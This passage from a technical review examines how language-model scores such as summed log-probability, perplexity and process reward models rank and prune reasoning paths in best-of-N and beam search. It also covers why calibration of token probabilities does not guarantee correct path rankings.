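The experiment does not prove that the scores ignore logic, because selection accuracy changes only when an incorrect path replaces a correct one at the top of the ranking, or the reverse. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 was about 94%, so most questions probably had few incorrect paths to choose by mistake.

On other benchmarks, disrupting the score can't lower accuracy much for a different reason, which is that normal scoring barely beats chance. Choosing among Phi's paths at random gives 23.9% on GPQA-Diamond, and normal scoring gives 24.9%, a difference of about two questions. Qwen's results on GSM8K are also suspicious. Its accuracy was about 36% on these school-level problems but 94% on competition problems, which suggests a fault in extracting or grading the answers.

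Kim and Kim shuffled all ten paths for a question, so every path's score may have fallen by a similar amount. The ranking would then stay the same even if the score were very sensitive to order. A more direct test would corrupt one step of a path and measure how much that path's score falls.

Accuracy also measures only whether the final answer is correct, so it can miss invalid steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a correct answer can come from a shortcut and recommends checking the steps mechanically where possible, as Saparov and He did.

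The results do support a narrower conclusion, that engineers can't take good selection accuracy as evidence that a score checks the reasoning. Any help these scores gave in choosing an answer was nearly as large when they were computed without the earlier steps.

### A contrastive score

Kim and Kim propose subtracting the part of the score that a step earns without its context:

$$R_{\text{causal}}(y)=R(y)-\alpha\,\hat R(y).$$

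Here $R$ is the normal score of path $y$, $\hat R$ is its score with the question and earlier steps hidden, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Suppose a stock phrase has a mean log-probability of −0.3 in context and −0.5 alone, while a specific calculation has −0.4 in context and −2.0 alone. The stock phrase has the higher normal score, but its contrastive score is −0.05, compared with 0.6 for the calculation, because the calculation is predictable only from what came before.

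With self-certainty as $R$, average accuracy rose from 38.72% to 39.11%. Accuracy rose by 1.54 points on GPQA-Diamond, or about three questions per model, and by 0.90 points on LogiQA. It barely changed on MATH-500 and fell slightly on the other two benchmarks. A separate table of results for different values of $\alpha$ implies an average gain of less than 0.1 points at the same setting.

The contrastive score is more sensitive to disruption, as Kim and Kim intended. Shuffling lowered its accuracy by 1.0 point and using the small scorer lowered it by 4.0, compared with 0.5 and 2.2 for plain self-certainty. But when Kim and Kim hid only the earlier steps in $\hat R$ and left the question visible, accuracy was 38.59%, slightly below plain self-certainty. The contrastive score's improvement may therefore come from rewarding text that fits the question rather than text that follows from earlier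 steps.

The method also does not address one of the four mechanisms. In the Rick example, adding 9 and 12 depends on the earlier steps as strongly as adding 36 and 12 would, so a score that rewards this dependence rewards both additions.

### Hesitation in correct and incorrect chains

A model sometimes interrupts its reasoning to reconsider, and the evidence conflicts on whether this is a good or a bad sign. In *THINKROUTER*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability of the most probable token at each position for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on science questions and programming tasks. In most cases, chains that ended in a wrong answer had fewer positions where this probability was low, which indicates less uncertainty.

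But the models used a method called Soft Thinking, which feeds the model a weighted mixture of the most probable tokens at each position instead of committing to one. Xu and colleagues suspect that mixing incompatible options adds noise and makes the model confident in a poorly supported answer. If so, the pattern may not occur in ordinary text. Their method, ThinkRouter, writes a normal token when confidence is low and uses the mixture otherwise. On science and mathematics, it was more accurate than Soft Thinking on average for all four models they tested, by 5.6 to 13.8 points.

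In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite association in ordinary chains. They measured the probability that two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models assigned to particular words at the start of each new paragraph. The table gives the average probabilities in percent.

| Word | R1-32B, correct chains | R1-32B, incorrect | QwQ-32B, correct | QwQ-32B, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
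| Therefore | 4.14 | 1.60 | 7.58 | 3.59 |
| The | 5.02 | 3.14 | 5.49 | 8.54 |
| Alternatively | 3.74 | 8.98 | 7.81 | 17.75 |
| Wait | 15.40 | 25.75 | not listed | not listed |

Words that signal a change of direction were more probable in incorrect chains, which agrees with the slight excess of "Wait" that Mallappa found in the length audit. The comparison is across different questions, so hard questions may explain part of the gap by causing both hesitation and wrong answers. "The" was more probable in correct chains for one model and in incorrect chains for the other, so these probabilities need checking for each model.

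Hesitation can be more common in incorrect chains and still help a model reason. When Hwang and colleagues prevented models from writing the words that were more probable in incorrect chains, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. Blocking the words that were more probable in correct chains lowered accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively. A third model, trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples, improved in both tests. Its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 71.2% without the words associated with incorrect chains, and to 74.9% without those associated with correct chains.

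*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) suggests that what follows the hesitation matters. In 500 chains from five open reasoning models, wrong answers were more common when exploration made up a large share of the chain, but exploration followed by checking or renewed analysis was associated with correct answers.

A "Wait" with a probability of 0.15 lowers the summed log-probability by 1.9, whether the model goes on to repair a mistake or to make another one. Pruning at that point could remove a path just as the model begins to correct a mistake.

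The conflict might also arise because models fail in different ways. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained some classifiers to predict wrong answers from the uncertainty in the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of a chain, and others from the uncertainty in the whole chain. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark, some early portion predicted failure better than the whole chain. The researchers call these committed failures, in which the model settles on a wrong approach early. In the other nine, the whole chain was about as good or better, which they interpret as uncertainty that persists to the end.

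The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is weaker than the 14-to-9 split suggests. A combination counts as committed only if an early portion did better, so all 14 show this advantage by definition. Most of the individual differences are also too small to distinguish from zero. The classification also does not directly resolve the conflict over gpt-oss-20b on GPQA, where Thoria and colleagues found persistent uncertainty, while Xu and colleagues reported fewer uncertain positions in failed chains. Soft Thinking may explain the difference, and repeating Xu and colleagues' measurement on ordinary chains would test that.

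## What pruning demands of the score at every step

Faults in the score that mislead best-of-N also mislead beam search. Pruning also requires two things, which are the third and fourth premises of the argument for it. The correct path must rank high enough to be kept every time the search prunes, and the top candidates must not rank high mainly by luck.

### Coverage and prefix competitiveness

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* gives the third premise a precise form. It analyses a beam search that ranks prefixes by summed log-probability and leaves the final choice to a reward model, a separate model that scores complete answers. The analysis follows one correct path with tokens $a^\star_1,\dots,a^\star_L$. The coverage coefficient at position $t$ is one over the probability of the correct token there:

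$$C_t=\frac{1}{P(a^\star_t\mid q,a^\star_1,\dots,a^\star_{t-1})}.$$

The higher a correct token's coefficient, the less likely the model is to write it. For example, a correct token with a probability of 0.02 has a coefficient of 50, and the model writes it about once in 50 draws.

The product of the coefficients along the path is the inverse of the path's probability. If each of 40 correct tokens has a probability of 0.8, every coefficient is 1.25 and their product is about 7,500. Best-of-N would therefore have to sample about 7,500 complete paths, on average, to find the correct one. A search that discards wrong prefixes as it goes only has to find one fairly likely token at a time. This is the main advantage of pruning, provided the score correctly identifies which prefixes to discard.

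The condition that makes it do so is called prefix competitiveness. At every depth $t$, the correct prefix $s^\star_t$ must beat every other prefix $s_t$ of the same length by an average margin of at least $\kappa$ per token:

$$\frac{S(s^\star_t)-S(s_t)}{t}\ \ge\ \kappa\ >\ 0,$$

where $S$ is the summed log-probability. Path C in the earlier toy tree fails this test after one step, where its probability is 0.2 and path A's is 0.5.

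If the correct prefix must outscore every rival at every step, then the correct token must be the most probable choice at every position, because the rivals include prefixes that differ only in their last token. Greedy decoding would then find the whole path, so an engineer who could read the exact probabilities would not need a beam.

The total lead also has to grow with length, because $\kappa$ is an average per token. With $\kappa=0.01$, the correct prefix must be 2.7 times as probable as any rival after 100 tokens, and about 22,000 times as probable after 1,000. A mistake that lowers the score only once, as the wrong number of wolves probably did in the hunter example, doesn't produce a growing lead. A single penalty of 0.69 averages only 0.0017 per token over 400 tokens.

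Different wordings of the same argument are also a problem, because the paper allows several correct paths but still requires the one it follows to outscore the prefixes of all the others by the full margin. A proof that opens with "All cats are carnivores" must therefore be clearly more probable than the same proof opening with "Cats are carnivores".

The condition can be loosened to allow a few rivals that score too high. If three rivals break the rule at some depth, a beam of eight has the same guarantee that a beam of five would have without them. This is closer to the third premise, which only requires the correct prefix to stay within the beam. But the looser condition is enough only if a reward model makes the final choice, because choosing by summed log-probability could select one of the three exceptions.

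### Losing the correct path however many samples the search draws

Without prefix competitiveness, more sampling may not help. The paper proves this with an example whose answer is a single token. The model gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 and a wrong one 7/8. The search has no access to these probabilities, so it draws $N$ tokens and, with a beam width of 1, keeps the more frequent one.

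The search keeps the correct token only if that token makes up at least half of the draws, but on average it makes up an eighth. By Markov's inequality, its share reaches half, which is four times the average, with probability at most 1/4. The search therefore loses the correct token with probability at least 3/4 for every $N$.

Drawing more samples makes the correct token more likely to lose, because the model gives the wrong token a higher probability and extra draws reflect that more accurately. A single draw produces the correct token 12.5% of the time, but the chance that it makes up at least half of 12 draws is only about 0.2%.

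The example ends after one token, so the wrong path also has the higher final score, which makes this a scoring error. A beam of two would keep both tokens, and the reward model could then be used to choose between them.

### Why the samples needed can grow with the square of coverage

Even when prefix competitiveness holds, estimates based on counting can cause the search to drop the correct path. The paper proves that, for coverage coefficients $C$ of 50 or more, there are models for which a beam of two or more loses the correct path at least half the time if the search draws no more than $C^2/16$ tokens per prefix. That limit is 156 draws for a coefficient of 50 and 625 for a coefficient of 100.

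A rare token that appears in a small sample looks much more probable than it is. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.02 at the first position, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over 100 million wrong tokens. A sample of 100 will contain the correct token about twice and about 98 different wrong tokens once each. The search therefore estimates the probability of each of these wrong tokens at 0.01, although the true value is about one in 100 million.

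In the paper's construction, only two tokens can follow a wrong first token, each with probability 0.5. After two positions, each wrong prefix has an estimated probability of about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, while the correct prefix has 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so the wrong prefixes fill the beam. In general, a wrong prefix has a probability of roughly $1/(2N)$ and the correct one roughly $1/C^2$, so the correct prefix ranks higher only when $N$ exceeds about $C^2/2$.

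Before ranking, confidence-filtered beam search removes flukes by discarding any token whose share of the draws falls below a threshold set slightly under the correct token's true probability. For a path of ten tokens, the threshold in this example is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, so a token has to appear at least twice in 100 draws, and almost none of the wrong tokens do. With the filter, the number of draws that is enough grows almost in proportion to $C$ instead of $C^2$, as long as the path length, the margin and the required reliability stay fixed.

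This result describes a rate of growth and is little help in planning a budget. The sufficient number also grows with the square of the path length and with $1/\kappa^2$. With a coefficient of 50 and $\kappa=1$, the largest $\kappa$ the theorem uses, the guarantee requires about 11,000 draws per prefix. The ideal threshold also depends on the probability of the correct token, which nobody knows in advance. The practical version instead uses a fraction, such as 30%, of the most frequent token's share.

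The lower bound applies only to probabilities estimated by sampling. The paper assumes a model that returns text without log-probabilities, as several commercial models now do. With access to the log-probabilities, the search would score each wrong token at its true value, and the correct prefix would easily score highest. A search over whole steps would still have to sample the correct step before scoring it.

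The hard example also needs a vocabulary much larger than $C^4$, which is 6.25 million tokens for a coefficient of 50. Real vocabularies have at most a few hundred thousand tokens. There are enough possible reasoning steps to meet this requirement, so a search that estimated step probabilities by counting might run into the problem.

### Experiments with the filtered beam

The paper's main experiments use a simulated language model with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and answers of ten tokens. The filter helped most when the correct path had a total probability of 0.01. At 0.3, most methods performed about equally well. In another test, the paths grew from 2 to 40 tokens, and correct tokens had an average probability of about 0.8. As the paths grew, accuracy fell quickly for best-of-N and majority voting, but less for beam search.

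The simulator defines the correct path as the most probable one, so the experiments can't test whether probable paths are correct. They show only how well each method finds a probable path.

A smaller experiment used a real model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 500 problems that required multiplying two 4 × 4 integer matrices. The search drew 12 tokens per prefix, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model selected among the finished paths. With a beam width of 2, accuracy was 37.2% without the filter and 38.8% with it, a difference of eight problems. Using similar numbers of sampled tokens, best-of-N with the same reward model reached 33.2% and majority voting reached 30.4%.

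Widening the beam had a much larger effect than filtering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for different filter settings.

| Beam width | No filter | Best filter setting | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 29.0 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 30.2 |
| 8 | 53.6 | 55.0 | 30.0 |

The strictest filter keeps only tokens that are at least 90% as frequent as the most frequent one, which usually leaves a single candidate. The search then resembles greedy decoding, and even a wide beam holds very few chains.

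Widening the beam helped here, whereas on AQuA it cut accuracy by more than half. This is probably because the reward model meant the summed log-probability only had to keep a correct path among the eight finalists, not rank it first. A wider beam also takes more computation, and the paper doesn't compare the wider beams with best-of-N when both use the same amount. Matrix multiplication is also a favourable task, since it probably leaves less room for alternative wordings than most reasoning does.

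### Wider beams with larger models

In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested beam search on larger models than most of this literature covers, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. Their search keeps the most probable prefixes and uses no reward model. They took questions from GPQA Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

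Widening the beam never gave a lasting benefit. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the width exceeded 2. Accuracy declined more gradually for models without reasoning training, and it stayed flat or fell for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared a beam of eight with majority voting over eight chains, using seven models and four benchmarks, with the two halves of AIME 2025 counted separately. Beam search did worse in 24 of the 28 comparisons, tied in two and did better in two. On AIME 2024, the seven models averaged 60.5% with beam search and 77.6% with majority voting. On GPQA, the averages were much closer, at 66.3% and 68.0%.

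Majority voting benefits from pooling eight answers, which is unrelated to pruning, so the decline with width is better evidence about pruning. It is unclear whether the search normalized its scores for length, so some of the decline may come from a preference for short or long paths. Each half of AIME 2025 has only 15 questions, so one question changes the result there by 6.7 points.

### How luck favours wrong candidates

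Noise in the score could explain why wider beams do harm. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) models each candidate's score as its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. One of the $n$ candidates is correct, and its quality is higher than that of the $n-1$ wrong ones by $\Delta$.

The wrong candidates have an advantage in numbers. The chance that a single error exceeds some value $x$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the number of wrong candidates with an error above $x$ is roughly $(n-1)e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$. The luckiest one has an error near the point where this number falls to one:

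$$(n-1)\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}.$$

This is how much luck alone raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong candidate. Luck adds nothing on average to the correct candidate's score, because that candidate has only one draw.

The formula overstates the bonus for pools of realistic size. In the earlier example with 99 wrong candidates and $\sigma=2$, it gives 6.1 instead of about 5. Dalal and colleagues also give a closer approximation, but they use the simple formula to decide how many candidates a search should consider. Setting the bonus equal to $\Delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the largest useful pool:

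$$\hat n=1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In their search, a beam of width $k$ extends each prefix $k$ times, so the pool contains $k^2$ candidates.

| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Largest useful pool | Widest useful beam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |

The exponent contains the square of $\Delta/\sigma$, so a modest improvement in the score allows a much larger pool. Raising the ratio from 2 to 2.33 nearly doubles the allowed pool size. Dalal and colleagues regard these widths as cautious, because a beam of width $k$ loses the correct path only when at least $k$ wrong candidates outscore it.

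### Perplexity against a process reward model

Dalal and colleagues compared two scores on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. One was the model's own perplexity, and the other came from Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The search generated whole steps, up to 24 per path, at a temperature of 0.7. With a beam width of 1, the model wrote one step at a time with no selection.

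The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over subjects and three repetitions.

| Model and score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 | −5.4 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | +3.4 |
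| Llama-3.1-8B, process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B, process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 | +8.9 |

Both halves of the table use the same search and models, so the difference in results comes from the score. Scoring with the process reward model improved all three models, while scoring with perplexity improved none of them, even with up to 16 candidates per step.

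The drops for Llama and Mistral are less certain than the contrast between the scores. At width 4, the standard errors are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so neither drop is much larger than chance could produce. But these standard errors include differences between subjects, so comparing the widths within each subject would be a more sensitive test.

The results fit the formula but don't test it independently. Dalal and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, which they say are not directly observable. They used the accuracies themselves to infer that the widest useful beam is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model.

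Their perplexity score is also equivalent to a mean log-probability over the question and all the steps so far, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about summed log-probability.

### A question lost by a margin of 0.009

Dalal and colleagues examined Mistral's results on high-school biology, where accuracy was 63.0% for single samples and 59.7% with a perplexity-scored beam of width 4. In one question, the search had 12 candidates at the second step. The top candidate scored −3.0405 and led to answer C, which the search returned. The runner-up scored −3.0496, a difference of 0.009, and led to the correct answer, A.

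A beam of four has room for the runner-up, and both candidates already contained an answer, so the mistake seems to lie in the final choice rather than in pruning an unfinished path.

The margin is also larger than it looks. If the scores are mean log-probabilities, as the paper defines them, and both texts have 300 tokens, a margin of 0.009 per token adds up to 2.7 in the summed log-probability. The model would then assign the wrong text about 15 times the probability of the correct one. Averaging over texts of equal length makes the difference smaller but doesn't change the ranking.

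Dalal and colleagues found that the gap between the top two candidates was under 0.1 in 44.3% of the 2,770 selections in this subject. They propose this gap, or margin, as a diagnostic because anyone can measure it without knowing the correct answers. If the top two candidates are usually nearly tied, the score may be unable to separate good steps from bad ones.

A small margin can also have harmless causes. The top two candidates may both be correct, in which case either choice is fine. Margins also shrink as the pool grows. For normally distributed scores, the average gap between the top two is 0.73 standard deviations with four candidates and 0.48 with 16. The cut-off of 0.1 would mean something different for a process reward model, whose scores are probabilities between 0 and 1. A margin is more informative when an engineer compares it with the spread of the pool's scores and checks,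 on questions with known answers, whether wide margins go with correct choices.

The study also lists 25 of the questions that the single sample got right and the beam search got wrong, and reports that the wrong path consistently had the better score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search selects for high scores, so its paths, right or wrong, should usually outscore single samples. The study lacks a comparison with questions that the beam search got right and the single sample got wrong.

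### What noise alone cannot explain

Search degrades the answers only if it is less accurate than a random pick. Dalal and colleagues argue that this happens once the luck bonus exceeds $\Delta$, but their assumptions do not imply it. They compare the average score of the best wrong candidate with that of the correct one, instead of comparing the accuracy of search with that of a random pick.

Suppose one of 16 candidates is correct. A random pick finds it 6% of the time. Under the study's assumptions, the correct candidate has the top score 26% of the time when $\Delta/\sigma$ is 1, even though the largest useful pool is supposedly 2.6. That rises to 59% when the ratio is 2 and 70% when it is 2.33. Noise makes selection by score less reliable, but still much better than chance.

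A larger pool also contains more correct candidates, which the assumption of a single correct candidate leaves out. If a model is right 40% of the time, $\Delta/\sigma=1$, and the errors are normal as before, the top-scoring candidate is correct 64% of the time in a pool of four and 80% of the time in a pool of 16. Accuracy keeps rising with pool size and approaches 100%.

A more general result comes from Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*. They analyse rejection sampling, which keeps drawing answers to a question until one scores above a threshold. Let $\pi$ be the accuracy of a single sample, $T$ the share of correct answers that pass the threshold, and $F$ the share of wrong answers that pass. The accuracy of the accepted answer is

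$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}.$$

If the score is unrelated to correctness, $T$ equals $F$ and the accuracy is still $\pi$. It falls below $\pi$ only if wrong answers pass more often than correct ones. For example, if $\pi$ is 0.4 and the threshold accepts 10% of the correct answers but 20% of the wrong ones, accuracy drops to 25%. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N and rejection sampling approach the same accuracy as both use more samples.

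High thresholds matter most here, because a large pool returns only candidates with extreme scores. A score can rank correct answers higher overall, with an AUROC above 0.5, and still have mostly wrong answers at the very top. A confident, repetitive path could end up there. Dorner and colleagues also prove that results with few samples generally can't predict results with many. This weakens another suggestion by Dalal and colleagues, to compare widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions before deciding whether to go wider.

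The conclusion also holds when the errors aren't normally distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies selection for ever higher scores when errors are independent of quality. If extreme errors are very rare, as in a normal distribution, the true quality of the selected items rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. If extreme errors are common enough, the selected items end up no better or worse on average than unselected ones. Kwa and colleagues add that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice.

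If the falls for Llama and Mistral are real, they therefore need a cause beyond noise, such as a score that favours wrong steps. The perplexity score in the experiment could do this because it averages over the question as well as the reasoning, so a longer step gives the question less weight. Suppose the question has 100 tokens with a mean log-probability of −2, and every reasoning token has −0.3. After 50 reasoning tokens the average is −1.43, and after 150 it is −0.98. The longer text scores better although its reasoning tokens are no easier to predict. If wrong steps tend to be longer, as whole incorrect solutions often are, the search would tend to keep them. Ranking the same candidates by length alone would show whether this happened. The summed log-probability avoids this bias because the question adds the same amount to every candidate's total, but it favours short steps instead.

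Repeated pruning can turn a score's slight bias toward wrong steps into a large loss of correct paths. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* builds on the observation that small errors in a learned score for unfinished text can grow during generation until standard decoding methods fail badly. Suppose each round of pruning keeps a correct path 98% as often as a random choice would. A test of single steps would hardly detect the difference, but after 24 steps the chance of finishing on a correct path would be 38% lower than with random pruning.

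## What calibration of token probabilities does and does not guarantee

Researchers have found that some language models are well calibrated. Calibration can concern the next token, a whole reasoning path or the final answer, and a model can have one kind without the others. None of these kinds guarantees that, of two paths for the same question, the one with the higher summed log-probability is more likely to be correct.

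### Tokens, paths and answers

A model's next-token probabilities are calibrated if, among all the tokens it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are the ones that come next in real text. Because calibration is measured on average, a calibrated model can still be too confident in some contexts and too cautious in others, as long as the errors cancel out.

Errors that cancel out across tokens can still distort path probabilities. Suppose every text in a collection states a unit twice, and 60% use metres both times while 40% use feet both times. A crude model that ignores the first unit when it predicts the second gives "metres" a probability of 0.6 in both places.

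| Text | Model's probability | Share of real texts |
|---|---|---|
| metres, metres | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| metres, feet | 0.24 | 0 |
| feet, metres | 0.24 | 0 |
| feet, feet | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because "metres" appears in each place in 60% of the texts. But the path probabilities are far off, and they rank the two inconsistent texts above the one that uses feet consistently. A real model would easily learn to repeat the unit, but it might miss a connection between two lines that are thousands of tokens apart, or one that takes a calculation to notice.

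If the model gave every possible next token exactly the right probability in every context, the chain rule would make its path probabilities right too. Nobody can check this directly for long paths, because a solution with a probability of $10^{-40}$ should appear only about once in $10^{40}$ samples.

Answer calibration is easier to test. The probability of an answer $a$ is the sum over all the paths that lead to it:

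$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_{y\,:\,\text{answer}(y)=a}P(y\mid q).$$

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimate this sum by sampling 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and grouping those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The model's confidence is the largest group's share of the responses, as in a majority vote, and the probability of any single path is not used to calculate it. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer is right on about 70% of the questions where it has a 70% share.

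When a model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, the token, the path and the answer are the same thing. Good calibration on such questions therefore does not imply good calibration on answers that follow a page of reasoning.

### Accurate predictions of mistaken text

Calibrated token probabilities reflect how often people write something, not whether it is true, so they can be high for a common mistake. If 70% of the pages that answer a certain question make the same mistake, a model that matches the distribution of those pages exactly gives the mistake a probability of 0.7.

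The difference is largest on a benchmark built from common misconceptions, such as TruthfulQA. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on it, because its correct answers differ systematically from the text that models learn from.

### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

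$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

A score can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for choosing between paths for the same question. In the earlier example, four of five paths are correct for the easy question and one of five for the hard one. Suppose a score gives every path for the easy question 0.8 and every path for the hard one 0.2. The score is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all ten paths is 0.80. But it can't be used to decide which of a question's paths to prune, because they all tie.

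The model in the earlier example, which always outputs 0.7, also has an ECE of zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, as harder to minimize this way, because it is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

A model's confidence can also discriminate between right and wrong answers without being calibrated. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. These values are poor estimates of accuracy, but they separate right from wrong answers perfectly.

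Plaut and colleagues found a weaker version of this in 14 chat models, including GPT-4 Turbo and open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets without reasoning first, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen letter. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But for the ten most accurate models, the probability separated right from wrong answers better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. The average AUROC was 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.62 for Mixtral 8x7B and 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the weakest model.

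AUROC rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83. Plaut and colleagues take this as a sign that discrimination will improve as models get better, but guessing may explain part of it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* derives a ceiling for multiple-choice questions. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, nothing in its output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Let $a$ be its accuracy, $c$ the chance of guessing right, and $K=(a-c)/(1-c)$ the share of answers it knows. The highest possible AUROC is then

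$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

With four options, the AUROC ceiling is 0.61 for a model with 30% accuracy and 0.97 for one with 87%. A weak model's AUROC can therefore be low because the model often guesses, rather than because its probabilities are faulty.

All these AUROCs compare different questions, so they do not show whether the probabilities can rank several paths for one question.

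### Recalibrating tokens can reorder paths

Engineers often correct an overconfident model by raising the temperature. This can reverse the ranking of paths, even though it never changes the order of the candidates for a single token.

Suppose paths A and B have the same score so far at both temperatures, and each has two tokens left. In path A, each of these tokens has probability 0.6, and the only alternative has 0.4. In path B, the first token has probability 0.9, with one alternative at 0.1, and the second has probability 0.41, with two alternatives at 0.295 each.

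| Path | First token | Second token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.360 |
| B, temperature 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.369 |
| A, temperature 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.303 |
| B, temperature 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.278 |

B leads at temperature 1 and A leads at temperature 2. The reason is that each position has its own normalizing constant. At temperature $\tau$, a path's new score is

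$$S_\tau(y)=\frac{S(y)}{\tau}-\sum_{t}\log Z_t,\qquad Z_t=\sum_{v}P(v\mid q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})^{1/\tau},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The first term keeps the old order. The second depends on the rejected alternatives, which the original score ignores. At temperature 2, $Z$ is 1.41 for each of A's choices, and 1.26 and 1.73 for B's. B loses more because its second choice had two strong rivals.

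Recalibration can also introduce a search error when chains are pruned. At temperature 1, a beam of width 1 correctly keeps B, the more probable path. At temperature 2, B still leads after the first of the two tokens, by 0.75 to 0.55, so the same beam would delete A even though A finishes with the higher score.

The example doesn't show which path is correct. A temperature that gives better token probabilities on average can make the ranking of paths better or worse, and the only way to find out is to test it on questions with known answers. An engineer who wants calibrated numbers without changing the ranking can instead apply an increasing function to the finished path scores, but best-of-N will then return the same path as before.

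Calibration matters when a method compares a chain's score with a fixed threshold instead of with the scores of other chains. For example, a rule such as "stop if the estimated chance of success is under 20%" depends on the estimate's actual value.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

The pretraining penalty described earlier also punishes misplaced confidence. Suppose the model gives its favourite answer a total probability of 0.7 on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Counting all the other answers together, its average penalty is

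$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3=0.696.$$

Lowering the model's confidence to 0.6 would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Training should produce such an improvement if it is easy to make.

Nakkiran and colleagues build this idea into a theory with three steps. The first, which they prove, is that a model's answers are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. The second is an assumption that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. The third is that the adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at a given answer. A model writes one token at a time, so to lower the total probability of all "Paris" answers, it must change its probabilities from the first token. For the second and third steps, they prove only weaker versions than the theory needs.

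The theory predicts that chain-of-thought reasoning should disturb calibration even in a base model. Before it starts writing, a model can often predict its answer to a trivia question, but usually not the result of a long calculation.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, and the models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after written reasoning. Almost all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. The same models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned first.

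They also trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Across model sizes and answering styles, this worked best for the best-calibrated models, as the theory predicts.

Base models that reason are underconfident, a kind of miscalibration that does not harm voting. If 60% of the samples for each question reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the vote is right every time, but the stated confidence is only 0.6, so the ECE is 0.4. A model can therefore be well calibrated when it answers without reasoning and still give better answers when it reasons.

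### What post-training does to calibration

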